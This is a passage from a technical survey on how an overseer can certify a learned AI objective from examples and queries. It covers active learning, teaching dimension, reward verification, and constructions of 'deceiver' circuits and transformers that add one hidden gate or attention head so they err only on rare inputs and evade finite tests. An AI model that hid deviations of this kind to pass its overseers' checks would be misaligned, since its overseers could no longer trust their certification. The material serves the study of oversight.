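The expected number of queries against a symmetric teacher is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of yes/no questions about inputs in which every possible sequence of answers fits some hypothesis. It is never more than log₂ N and can be much smaller. For example, it is 1 for the class of single strings, however many strings there are.

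The guarantee has two important limits. One applies when users flag a bad response without supplying a good one. With two possible labels, this requires no extra queries, because knowing that one label is wrong reveals the other. With k labels, Braverman and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that is larger by a factor of about k log k, and some classes do need that many.

The other limit is that the class must be finite. Suppose the target is a single positive whole number, and the number m comes up with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the target is 20 and the learner proposes 1, the teacher will return 20 only about once in 524,000 times. Otherwise the teacher returns 1, and the learner finds out only that 1 is wrong. The expected wait grows without limit as the target gets larger, so no bound on the expected number of queries holds for every target. If the target also comes from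 a fixed distribution, *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a bound by averaging over targets as well. This average is of little use to an overseer whose system has one of the rare objectives.

### Choosing the inputs

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, as an overseer does when testing a finished system.

The standard example is a threshold on the line from 0 to 1. The target labels an input yes if it is at or above an unknown w, and no otherwise. Suppose w is 0.3. The learner asks about 0.5 and gets a yes, so w is at most 0.5. It asks about 0.25 and gets a no, so w lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A yes at 0.375 narrows this to between 0.25 and 0.375. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce its width to 1/1,024. If inputs are spread evenly, any threshold in that interval is wrong on less than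 0.1% of them. Learning from random examples would take on the order of 1,000 labels to reach the same accuracy. In general, binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels for an error rate of ε, while learning from random examples needs about 1/ε.

Binary search works because it never asks a question whose answer is already settled. The region of disagreement of a version space V is the set of inputs on which at least two of its members differ:

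Dis(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h, h′ in V}.

After the three queries above, this region runs from 0.25 to 0.375. In the three-feature example, it contains every input except (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). Labels outside the region can't shrink the version space. A simple active learner, known as CAL after Cohn and colleagues, therefore goes through random inputs and requests labels only for those inside the region. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies the same idea to reward functions.

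The number of labels saved depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the learner approaches the target. The hypotheses that differ from the target on at most a fraction r of inputs have their own region of disagreement. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of that region's probability to r, over all r above ε. For thresholds, these hypotheses have thresholds between w − r and w + r, so their region of disagreement has width 2r and the coefficient is 2. With a coefficient this small, CAL needs few labels.

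Intervals are much harder. Suppose the target answers yes only inside some unknown interval, which may be very short. Every interval of width r or less is within r of the rule "always no", and together these intervals cover the whole line, so the region of disagreement doesn't shrink as r does, and the coefficient grows to 1/ε. If the line is cut into 1/ε slots of width ε, the yes-interval could be any one of them. As with the secret string, each no rules out only one candidate, so choosing the inputs is no better than drawing them at random, apart from a constant factor.

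But once the learner knows one input inside the interval, about log(1/ε) labels are enough to find both ends by binary search, as Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*. They suggest having a person look for that first input. For instance, someone building a hate-speech filter can find examples of hate speech with a web search, whereas a random batch of text might contain none.

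The method asks the person for a counterexample to the version space, which is an input that every remaining hypothesis gets wrong. Such an input proves that the current class is too simple, so the learner moves to a richer one. If the target consists of k separate intervals, the learner needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, and the number of labels grows only with powers of log(1/ε).

Hanneke proves in *Activized Learning* that, without noise and for a broad family of classes, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than passive learning for every nontrivial target. This is consistent with the interval example because the result concerns a fixed target as ε shrinks. An interval of width 0.01 takes about 100 random tries to find, however small ε is, and binary search then locates its endpoints quickly. But a learner that has seen only "no" labels can't tell whether the interval is empty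 or just very short. If it is empty, "always no" was correct from the start, and confirming this to within ε still takes about 1/ε labels. An overseer has to confirm a hypothesis before conceding, so a method that finds the right hypothesis quickly may not shorten the test much.

Active learning keeps its advantage under noise too. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* shows that when no hypothesis in the class is perfect, the main term in the number of labels is smaller than for passive learning by a factor proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate. The saving is large if that hypothesis is rarely wrong.

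It also matters whether the overseer can invent test inputs or must pick them from a collection, such as a log of real conversations. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares the two for rules that draw a flat boundary through the origin and answer yes on one side. For these rules only the direction of an input matters. Picking from a large enough collection requires nearly as few labels as inventing inputs if two conditions hold:

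- No flat boundary through the origin has a positive probability of containing an input.
- Every open set of directions, taken together with the opposite directions, has a positive probability.

If either condition fails, an overseer with an unlimited collection needs about 1/ε labels in some cases where one who invents inputs needs only about log(1/ε). Even when both conditions hold, nobody can say in advance how large the collection must be. For any fixed size, Sharma constructs a distribution in three or more dimensions for which the overseer needs about 1/ε labels, because the informative inputs are too rare to appear in the collection.

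### Learning a temporal specification

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that generates its own counterexamples. It tries to learn a formula that specifies which sequences of events, or traces, are acceptable, using logical operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the main example, a robot picks up and delivers objects, and every pickup must lead to a later delivery with no other pickup in between. The user knows what the robot should do but can't write the formula, so their main task is to say whether particular traces are acceptable.

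The learner works as follows:

1. It collects labels for a few initial traces, ten in most of the experiments. It then lists the formulas up to a certain size that fit those labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
2. It picks a rival from the version space and looks for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. It tries a pool of short traces first. If none of them works, it extends traces one event at a time, keeping track of what each formula still requires, until one formula is satisfied and the other isn't.
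3. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the user labels the trace. The label must refute either the hypothesis or the rival, and the learner discards every formula that conflicts with it.
5. The learner repeats this until it can't distinguish any remaining rival from its hypothesis.

At one point the robot learner's hypothesis is "after every pickup, a delivery eventually follows", and its rival is the true requirement. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies the hypothesis but not the rival. The user rejects the trace, so the rival becomes the new hypothesis.

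Each query eliminates at least one group of equivalent formulas. If the class contains K such groups, including the target's, the learner needs at most K − 1 queries after the initial sample. This bound is weak when K is large, but the learner did far better in experiments with a simulated user. It identified all 36 targets in every run, averaging 6.2 queries after the initial sample when any trace was possible. These runs involved up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. However, the experimenters set the learner's size limit just above the target's size, so the target was always in the class.

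Users can also give hints, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of queries by up to 16% when the learner used them to restrict its search. Incorrect hints used in the same way excluded the target in many runs, and the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. When the learner used hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, incorrect ones did no harm.

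**Equivalence in an environment.** Some traces can't occur in practice, so Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every trace the environment allows. In a simulated taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are equivalent because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. This definition makes the learner's task easier. In four such environments, the learner needed only 2.5 queries on average beyond the initial sample. But as with the robot's reward for floor C, the difference between the formulas could start to matter if someone changed the environment.

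As a final step, the learner can certify its hypothesis by freezing it and testing it on P new random traces. If the user's labels agree with the hypothesis on all of them, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on traces from the same distribution is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For 60 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 5%.

Roy and Huang checked how well this step catches mistakes by using a version of the learner that stops sooner. In each round, it compares its hypothesis with only three rivals and stops if it can't distinguish any of them from the hypothesis. When any trace was possible, this version returned a wrong formula in 44 runs, and 60 random tests exposed all of them. In the environments, it returned a wrong formula in 135 runs, of which 60 tests exposed 3 and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that passed differed from the target on at most 0.2% of random traces, so the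 statistical guarantee held even though they were not equivalent to the target. The learner had found the target every time when it compared its hypothesis with every rival.

### The teacher's search

All the results on equivalence queries assume a teacher who finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Even when the learner needs few queries, answering them can take the teacher an enormous amount of work. If the target set contains only a secret string of n bits, a learner who proposes the empty set needs just one counterexample, but the only one is the secret string itself, out of 2ⁿ possible strings. A teacher who doesn't already know the string and can only test inputs one at a time may need about 2ⁿ tests, as with the combination lock.

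Missing answers to membership queries are less serious. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes a learner that remains efficient when the teacher can't answer a constant fraction of its questions about single inputs, though the learner still relies on equivalence queries to check its hypothesis. The method of Beygelzimer and colleagues also depends on a person finding counterexamples. If the person searching for hate speech overlooks an example that every remaining hypothesis gets wrong, the learner may stop with a class too simple to contain the target.

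Roy and Huang's learner doesn't need such a teacher because both formulas are written down, and a program can search through every way they might differ. Their implementation limits the length of each search and skips a rival formula if the search reaches that limit, though this didn't change any result in their experiments. An overseer of a neural network has neither the learned objective nor the intended one in a form that allows a complete search.

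## How many examples certify an objective

An overseer who can't check every input has to choose which ones to check. If even the best choice of a given number of inputs leaves a wrong objective in the version space, no test of that size can justify conceding. Certificate size is the smallest number of inputs that can rule out every wrong objective.

Let f be the intended objective and H the hypothesis class, and suppose there are finitely many possible inputs. A certificate is a set of inputs, labelled by f, that rules out every member of H that differs from f. The certificate size, cert(f, H), is the number of inputs in the smallest certificate. In the three-feature example, the certificate size for "feature A" is 1 when H has three members and 8 when it has all 256.

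Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study the same quantity from the side of a teacher who picks examples for a student. They define the teaching dimension of a class as the largest certificate size among its members:

td(H) = max over f in H of cert(f, H).

A teacher and student could cheat by agreeing on a code, such as "if I show you the seventh input, the answer is the seventh rule". To prevent this, Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any student who picks a rule consistent with them. An overseer needs the same guarantee, since training might have produced any rule consistent with the examples.

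Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't let an overseer use fewer queries than the certificate size, because if the system answers every query as intended, the queries justify conceding only if they form a certificate.

### Short and long certificates

Some objectives have very short certificates. Suppose there are five features and the hypothesis class contains every rule that requires certain features to be present or absent. For the rule "feature 1 absent, features 2 and 5 present", Goldman and Kearns give a certificate of five examples.

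| Input | Label | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|
| 01001 | yes | The rule accepts this input |
| 01111 | yes | Features 3 and 4 don't matter |
| 11001 | no | Feature 1 must be absent |
| 00001 | no | Feature 2 must be present |
| 01000 | no | Feature 5 must be present |

A rule with r conditions needs r + 2 examples, or r + 1 if it has a condition on every feature. With 20 features and three conditions, five of the 1,048,576 possible inputs are enough.

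Other objectives have no short certificate. If the rule "always no" is added to the class of single secret strings, each single-string rule has a certificate of one example, the string itself labeled yes. But certifying "always no" takes every string, since each example rules out only one rival. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class has the largest possible teaching dimension, one less than its number of members, removing a single member reduces the teaching dimension to 1.

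This class has a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension is the usual measure of a class's simplicity in learning theory, and it is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Because it is so low here, a learner needs few random examples to find a rule that is usually right. But a low VC dimension does not guarantee a short certificate. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite class of VC dimension 1 in which no member has a finite certificate.

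In a finite class of N members, at least one has a certificate of at most log₂ N examples. One can find it by repeatedly picking an input on which two of the remaining members disagree and keeping only the members on the smaller side. Each step discards at least half of them, so after at most log₂ N steps one member is left, and the inputs picked along the way certify it. However, an overseer starts with a particular intended objective, which may not be the member this procedure finds and may need more examples to certify.

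Finding the shortest certificate is also hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the set cover problem, where each input covers the rivals it would expose and the aim is to cover every rival with as few inputs as possible. No known algorithm solves this efficiently in general. An overseer can get within a logarithmic factor of the shortest certificate by repeatedly picking the input that exposes the most remaining rivals, but only if they can list the rivals.

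### Deceivers that err in different places

Certificates become long when many deceivers err on separate inputs. Suppose the class contains k deceivers g₁, …, gₖ, and let Eᵢ be the set of inputs on which gᵢ differs from f. If the sets Eᵢ are nonempty and pairwise disjoint, then cert(f, H) ≥ k.

An example eliminates the deceiver gᵢ only if its input lies in Eᵢ. Since the sets don't overlap, each example eliminates at most one deceiver. With fewer than k examples, at least one deceiver still agrees with every label, so the examples are not a certificate.

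Every example in a smallest certificate must rule out some rival that the other examples miss, or the overseer could drop that example. Each of these rivals is therefore wrong on exactly one input in the certificate, and no two are wrong on the same input. The star number is the largest possible number of such rivals. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) explains it as a count of hypotheses that each make one "surgical edit" to a set of predictions. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), it equals the worst-case certificate size over all labellings and all finite pools of inputs.

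### One extra gate

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that a class needs very little extra capacity to contain a huge number of these deceivers. The paper begins with threshold circuits, which are built from threshold gates. Each gate multiplies each input by a whole-number weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Gates can feed into other gates, and a circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output.

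One of their examples is an objective that answers yes if exactly one feature is present or if all of them are. With 20 features, of which k are present, two gates can compute it:

- The first gate outputs q = 1 if k ≥ 2, and q = 0 otherwise.
- The output gate answers yes if k − 19q ≥ 1.

Suppose the hypothesis class contains every function that circuits with at most two gates can compute. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the smallest certificate then consists of the 232 inputs with 0, 1, 2, 19 or 20 features present.

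If the class also allows a third gate, it contains a deceiver for every possible input p:

1. The new gate adds up the features that are present in p and subtracts the others. The total equals the number of features in p only when the input is p itself, and is smaller for every other input. With that number as its threshold, the gate outputs 1 on p and 0 elsewhere.
2. The output gate gives this signal a weight of 41 or −41, enough to outweigh everything else it receives. If p has ten features, its original score is 10 − 19 = −9 and the answer is no. The new gate raises the score to 32, so the answer becomes yes.
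3. On every other input the new gate outputs 0, and the circuit answers as before.

This produces 1,048,576 deceivers, each wrong on a different input. A certificate must therefore contain every input, so one gate raises its size from 232 to 1,048,576.

The general theorem applies to every function f that a circuit with s gates and a given depth of at least 2 can compute. In the class of circuits with s + 1 gates and the same depth, the certificate size of f is at least 2ᵗ for any t from 1 to n, where n is the number of features. The extra gate detects one pattern in t of the features. The deceiver outputs the same answer for every input with that pattern, using whichever answer is wrong on at least half of those inputs.

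In an earlier, narrower result, *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that the class of polynomial-size monotone formulas, which are built without negation, has an exponential teaching dimension. This means that for a given input size, at least one target in the class is hard to certify. Adding the extra gate makes every target in the smaller class hard to certify, including those that had short certificates before. The halving argument guarantees that some members of the larger class still have short certificates, but none of them belongs to the smaller class.

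### One extra attention head

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called residual coordinates, for each position in its input, and attention heads move information between positions. In the theorem, a head averages information from only the positions to which it gives the highest score.

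To build a deceiver, they add one head in the last layer and six coordinates:

1. Four of the coordinates record whether a position lies outside the chosen pattern, matches it or conflicts with it.
2. The new head scores these cases 0, 1 and 2. If any position conflicts with the pattern, the head reads only conflicting positions, which all carry the value 0. If none does, it reads the matching positions, which carry the value 1. Its output is therefore 1 exactly when the input contains the pattern.
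3. The other two coordinates each carry a copy of this output to the end of the network. Each copy pushes the final score towards the deceiver's fixed answer by the largest amount the number format allows. A single push towards "no" could leave the score at exactly zero, which counts as yes, so the construction uses two.
4. The rest of the network ignores the new coordinates, and its answers to other inputs stay the same.

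Every function the original architecture can compute then has a certificate size of at least 2ᵗ in the enlarged architecture, for any t up to the input length. The attention in this model is idealised, since ordinary transformers spread attention over many positions. Still, developers rarely know the smallest network that could compute the intended objective, and they usually choose one with more capacity than it needs.

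### Tolerating some mistakes

An overseer who accepts a few errors can use an approximate certificate, which only has to rule out hypotheses that make more mistakes than the overseer tolerates. Whether this shortens the test depends on whether the overseer limits the number of mistakes or their share of all inputs.

Suppose the overseer of the 20-feature system tolerates seven wrong inputs. A gate that reads 16 features responds to a block of 16 inputs, and the resulting deceiver is wrong on at least eight of them. There are 65,536 such blocks, so the overseer needs at least that many examples.

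It is far easier to certify that an objective is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Every hypothesis that the overseer still has to rule out is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. The average input therefore exposes more than 1% of these hypotheses, so at least one input must too. If the overseer chooses such an input each time, each example leaves less than 99% of the remaining hypotheses, so a class of N hypotheses needs at most about 100 × ln N examples. For the circuits and transformers in the theorems, this number grows only polynomially with the number of features. But an objective within the 1% limit can still be wrong on over 10,000 inputs with 20 features, and on about 10²⁸ with 100.

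A short certificate is only useful to an overseer who can find it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules "the left number is greater than the right" and "the left number is greater than or equal to the right". If these are the only candidates, any pair of equal numbers is a certificate. For two random 20-bit numbers, however, the rules disagree only once in 1,048,576 pairs on average. An overseer who knew the two candidates would test an equal pair immediately, while an overseer who sampled at random would probably check hundreds of thousands of pairs before finding one.

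### Faulty models in an addition task

The deceivers in the proofs have hand-built parts, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also studied errors that arise from training. They trained small transformers, each with about 205,000 parameters, to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. During training, the models also received the correct intermediate steps, such as the carries.

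The researchers accepted a model only when it made no errors on two fixed checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, a check included the correct sum and every version of it with one bit changed. They collected 150 accepted models for each number length and ran them on a much larger test set, built the same way from pairs held out of training.

| Bits per number | Test examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model | Fewest examples that expose all faulty models |
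|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models made the same mistake, so exposing all of them takes ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models had entirely separate errors.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis picked these examples after finding the errors. An overseer who sampled the 10-bit test set at random would need 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of it, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error in each of the ten models. The number is this high mainly because one model made only one error in the whole test set, and a random sample of 20,000 examples would include that error about 0.6% of the time.

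Sampling where errors were more likely helped somewhat. The researchers tried a subset with only the correct sums and changes to the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this subset is a third of the test set but contains 65 of the 72 inputs on which any model erred. But some models had only one error in the subset, so a 95% chance of finding that error still required sampling at least 95% of the subset. One of the 12-bit models had no errors in it.

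Even the models that passed the full test may not be correct. There are about 2.1 billion possible inputs at 10 bits, and the test set includes no proposed sum that is wrong in more than one bit.

### Whether training produces deceivers

The theorems cover every function that an architecture can represent, but training is more likely to produce some of these functions than others. Ordinary training seems unlikely to create a gate that responds to one input in a million. If it rarely produces functions with such gates, a short certificate might be enough to rule out the remaining alternatives. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave this possibility open.

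Knowing a learner's tendencies can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. György and colleagues consider a learner that separates yes cases from no cases with a flat boundary, which it always places as far as possible from the nearest examples. They prove that for any target rule of this form with d yes/no features, some training set of at most 2d + 2 examples teaches the learner exactly that rule. With 20 features, that is at most 42 examples. But the training set has to suit the learner, and they expect the same examples to work very badly for a neural network. They also warn that more powerful learners need larger sets, which may be infeasible to compute.

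A preference for simple rules can also help, even with inputs of any length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting symbols and used to model what transformers can compute. If the learner picks the simplest program that fits the data, labels for all strings up to a certain length identify a one-layer target exactly. That length grows no faster than the square of the precision of the program's parameters.

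This approach does not work for two-layer programs in general. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the programs. If one could, checking all strings up to that length would settle whether any two programs are equivalent, and therefore whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, but it is proven that no algorithm can settle the second question. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do, a length exponential in the size of the transformer is sufficient, and in the worst case the overseer needs a string that long.

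The addition experiment offers some support for the objection. The faulty 10-bit models made between 1 and 29 test errors, whereas a deceiver built by the method in the proof would wrongly accept more than two million inputs. Training evidently did not produce deceivers of that kind. But different models made errors in different places, which is what makes certificates long, and more models were faulty when the numbers were longer. The experiment covered only three sizes of one small task, which is too little to tell whether this trend continues.

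The theorems show that a short list of correct answers is not enough on its own to justify conceding, but they give no reason to expect a deceiver in any particular model. Evidence about training, added to the correct answers, could justify conceding, unless someone has deliberately hidden a deviation.

### Certifying agreement on chosen queries

An overseer can narrow the set of queries on which the objectives have to agree, instead of narrowing the hypothesis class. Engineers who test software against a finite-state specification narrow the class, capping the number of states to get finite test suites. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) narrows the queries for causal models, which describe how some variables determine others. The queries are interventions, in which the experimenter sets some variables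 by hand. Each intervention has a score that reflects how far it departs from the observed situation.

Like Roy and Huang's learner, the method repeatedly picks a query on which two remaining candidates disagree and discards any candidates that the answer contradicts. But it considers only interventions up to a maximum cost R, and stops when none of these separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the initial candidates, every remaining candidate now agrees with the real system on all interventions of cost at most R. Several models may remain, but they can differ only on interventions above that limit. The overseer can verify the stopping condition without knowing the true model, because the condition depends only on the remaining candidates' predictions. If each intervention has two possible results and the initial candidates fall into C groups that behave differently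 within the limit, any method needs at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. Each image had three handwritten digits. One digit determined which of the other two the network should classify as large or small. In the observed images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time.

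The researchers then audited 15 networks that their candidate models were designed to describe, by recolouring digits or swapping them for others. With a cost limit of 0.5, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify a network's output probability to within 0.05 on every allowed edit. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs on these networks in which the true model was among the candidates.

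The method gives no warning when the true model is missing from the candidates. Three further networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When the allowed interventions included setting that unit directly, 97% of the runs with a cost limit of 1 ended in a false certificate. The method chooses interventions on which the candidates disagree, but they all made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so disagreement among them could not prompt a test of it. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. Choosing interventions at random from the start revealed in 97% of runs that no candidate was correct.

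## Testing a robot's reward function with few questions

Certificates for circuits and transformers are long because those systems can represent so many deceivers. A test can be short if the overseer can assume that a robot plans well and that its reward depends on a few known features. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) aims for a "driver's test" that a person can give to any robot, with as few questions as possible, to verify that the robot's behaviour fits the person's values. A robot is exactly aligned if its policy is optimal for the intended reward from every starting state, which is the value-loss standard with ε set to 0.

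### Consistent and aligned rewards

Let OPT(R) be the set of optimal policies for a reward function R in a given environment. Two sets of reward functions matter for the test:

- The consistent reward set of a policy π contains every reward function that makes π optimal: CRS(π) = {R′ : π ∈ OPT(R′)}.
- The aligned reward set of an intended reward R contains every reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal for R as well: ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}.

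The all-zero reward shows why the overseer needs the aligned reward set as well as the consistent one. If every state is worth 0, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal. The zero reward is therefore in the consistent reward set of every policy, including the one the overseer wants. A robot with this reward might follow the intended policy today and the worst possible policy tomorrow, and act rationally both times. The aligned reward set excludes the zero reward, except in the trivial case where the intended reward also makes every policy optimal.

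Partial ties cause the same problem. At the junction where room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 9, a robot whose reward function assigns 10 to both may go to room A, as intended. Its reward function is consistent with that choice but not aligned, because it rates going to room B just as highly.

### From choices to inequalities

Suppose the reward is linear, so that R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w gives each feature a weight. The overseer knows the intended weights w and wants to test a robot whose weights are w′.

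Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the intended policy afterwards. The intended value of that action is w·Φ(s, a). If a is the best action in s and b is any other, the robot's weights should agree:

w′·[Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0.

Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half along a flat boundary through zero. If the differences in brackets are the rows of a matrix Δ, the whole test is Δw′ > 0, meaning every entry of Δw′ must be positive.

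The reasoning is simplest when each state has a single best action. If all the inequalities hold, no single change of action would improve the intended policy under the robot's weights, so that policy is optimal. Because the inequalities are strict, no other policy ties with it, and the robot will follow it. If an inequality fails, some departure from the intended policy is at least as good under those weights, so the robot has an optimal policy that the overseer doesn't want. Strict inequalities also exclude the zero reward, which would pass every test of the form "at least 0".

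In this example, a delivery robot's reward depends on how many parcels it delivers and how many puddles it crosses. The intended weights are 3 for a parcel and −2 for a puddle. The robot may face three choices, with no discounting.

| Choice | Intended action | Row of Δ (parcels, puddles) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a parcel from behind one puddle, or stay | Fetch it, since 3 − 2 = 1 | (1, 1) |
| Fetch a parcel from behind two puddles, or stay | Stay, since 3 − 4 = −1 | (−1, −2) |
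| Fetch a parcel by a dry path, or through one puddle | Take the dry path | (0, −1) |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so any robot that passes the first two tests also passes the third, and the overseer can drop it. In larger problems, the overseer can use linear programming to find the redundant rows.

| Robot's weights | First row | Second row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
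| 30, −20 | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| 10, −9 | 1 | 8 | Pass |
| 3, −1 | 2 | −1 | Fail: crosses two puddles for one parcel |
| 1, −4 | −3 | 7 | Fail: won't cross even one puddle |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail: may do anything |

A robot passes if its reward for a parcel is positive and its penalty for a puddle is between half that reward and all of it. The robot with weights 10 and −9 is exactly aligned for these choices, although it penalizes puddles more, relative to parcels, than the overseer intended. In a building with three parcels behind four puddles, the overseer would want the robot to go, since the overseer's weights give 9 − 8 = 1. The robot would stay, because its own weights give 30 − 36 = −6.

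### Four kinds of question

How many questions the overseer needs depends on what the robot can report. Suppose there are k features.

| The robot reports | How the overseer uses the answer | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | Computes Δw′ directly | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | Solves k linear equations for w′ | k, in states with linearly independent features |
| The values it assigns to states and actions | Works out the rewards of k states, then solves for w′ | For each of the k states, one action value and the value of every possible next state |
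| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Checks the sign of one row of Δw′ | One for each row that isn't redundant |

For value queries, the overseer can calculate the reward from the robot's values. An action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so subtracting the second part leaves the reward: R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γE[V′(s′)], where Q′ and V′ are the robot's action and state values. This works only if the overseer knows the transition probabilities.

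Preference questions require the least access to the robot. They reveal only whether w′ lies on the right side of each boundary. Testing a row requires a pair of trajectories whose feature totals differ in the right direction, which is easy to find in the puddle example because every action has a deterministic result. Every non-redundant row needs its own question, so the number of questions depends on the environment as well as on k.

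In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, a robot on an island had to reach a goal square without entering the water. The test consisted of two preference questions. One checked whether the robot would rather go to the goal than visit more land squares, and the other checked whether it preferred land to water.

People can rarely write down their reward weights, so the researchers also built a test from preferences alone, in a simulated driving task. They collected answers to 100 questions about pairs of trajectories and removed the redundant ones, which left six. With answers from a simulated person, this six-question test made no mistakes. In a small pilot with preference labels from real people, the accuracy was 72%.

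As with false labels, a single error in the answer key excludes the intended reward. If each of six answers had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 26% of tests would contain an error. Asking more questions would not help unless the overseer also allowed a robot to disagree with some answers.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the method from scratch in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* and found that it worked as originally reported. They also tested it in gridworlds with more actions and with rewards that were not linear in the features, where accuracy was still high, with few false positives or false negatives. These tests were also small simulations, and they don't extend the proof for linear rewards to non-linear ones.

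### Robots that show only their actions

An overseer may only be able to put a robot in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can verify exact alignment if the robot could have any policy.

A policy can choose its actions at random, so sampling them can miss rare errors. Suppose the robot errs in some state only once in a million times. An overseer who samples its action there 1,000 times has a 99.9% chance of seeing only correct actions. More samples would make the error easier to catch, but for any number of samples, there is a policy that errs too rarely to be caught reliably. Even a robot that never acts at random could be a deceiver that errs in a single state.

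Brown and colleagues therefore also study heuristics for robots that reveal only their actions. One is to ask what the robot would do in "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the alternatives. This focuses a small number of questions on the mistakes that would lose the most reward, but a robot can get all those states right and still make errors elsewhere.

If we assume that the robot is rational, its actions in different states must all maximise the same reward, so we can use its actions in some states to predict its actions in others. In the puddle example, if the robot will cross one puddle for a parcel but won't cross two, we know enough about its weights to predict that it will take a dry path when there is one.

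### Two queries for every environment

Brown and colleagues prove that two queries are enough to test a rational robot across the infinitely many environments that share the same states and intended reward, even if the transitions and actions differ. But each query returns an entire optimal policy, so in an environment with 1,000 states the overseer sees up to 1,000 actions per query.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses a gamble to test a robot's reward function with few queries. Suppose the best and worst states under the intended reward are worth 1 and 0, and another state, s, is worth 0.7. The overseer builds an environment in which a robot in s can either stay there forever or gamble. If it gambles, it goes to the best state with probability q and otherwise to the worst, and remains there. Staying and gambling are worth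 the same when q is exactly 0.7.

1. In the first environment, q is 0.71. An aligned robot gambles.
2. In the second environment, q is 0.69. An aligned robot stays.

A robot that makes both choices values s at between 0.69 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is its own reward for the worst state and 1 is its own reward for the best. It must also prefer the supposedly best state to the supposedly worst one. If it preferred the worst, raising q would make the gamble less attractive, so it could not refuse the gamble at 0.69 and accept it at 0.71.

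The overseer can test every other state with its own gamble in the same two environments, setting q slightly above and then slightly below the state's intended reward. If each of the robot's rewards is within δ of the intended one, its policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of intended value in any environment with discount factor γ. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2. Narrowing the gap between the two values of q lowers this bound without adding queries.

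The overseer can test for an exact match if the robot reports all its optimal actions, including ties. The overseer sets each q to exactly the intended value and checks that the robot treats staying and gambling as equally good. The second query checks that the robot prefers the best state to the worst.

The two-query test is consistent with the impossibility result for sampled actions because their assumptions differ. In the impossibility result, the robot can follow any policy and the overseer sees one action at a time, while the two-query test assumes a rational robot and gives the overseer its complete policy. The test also requires environments that few overseers could build. A physical corridor can't give a robot a 71% chance of arriving in the best room, so the overseer would have to use a simulation and trust that the robot applies the same reward there.

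### Learning a reward takes longer than checking one

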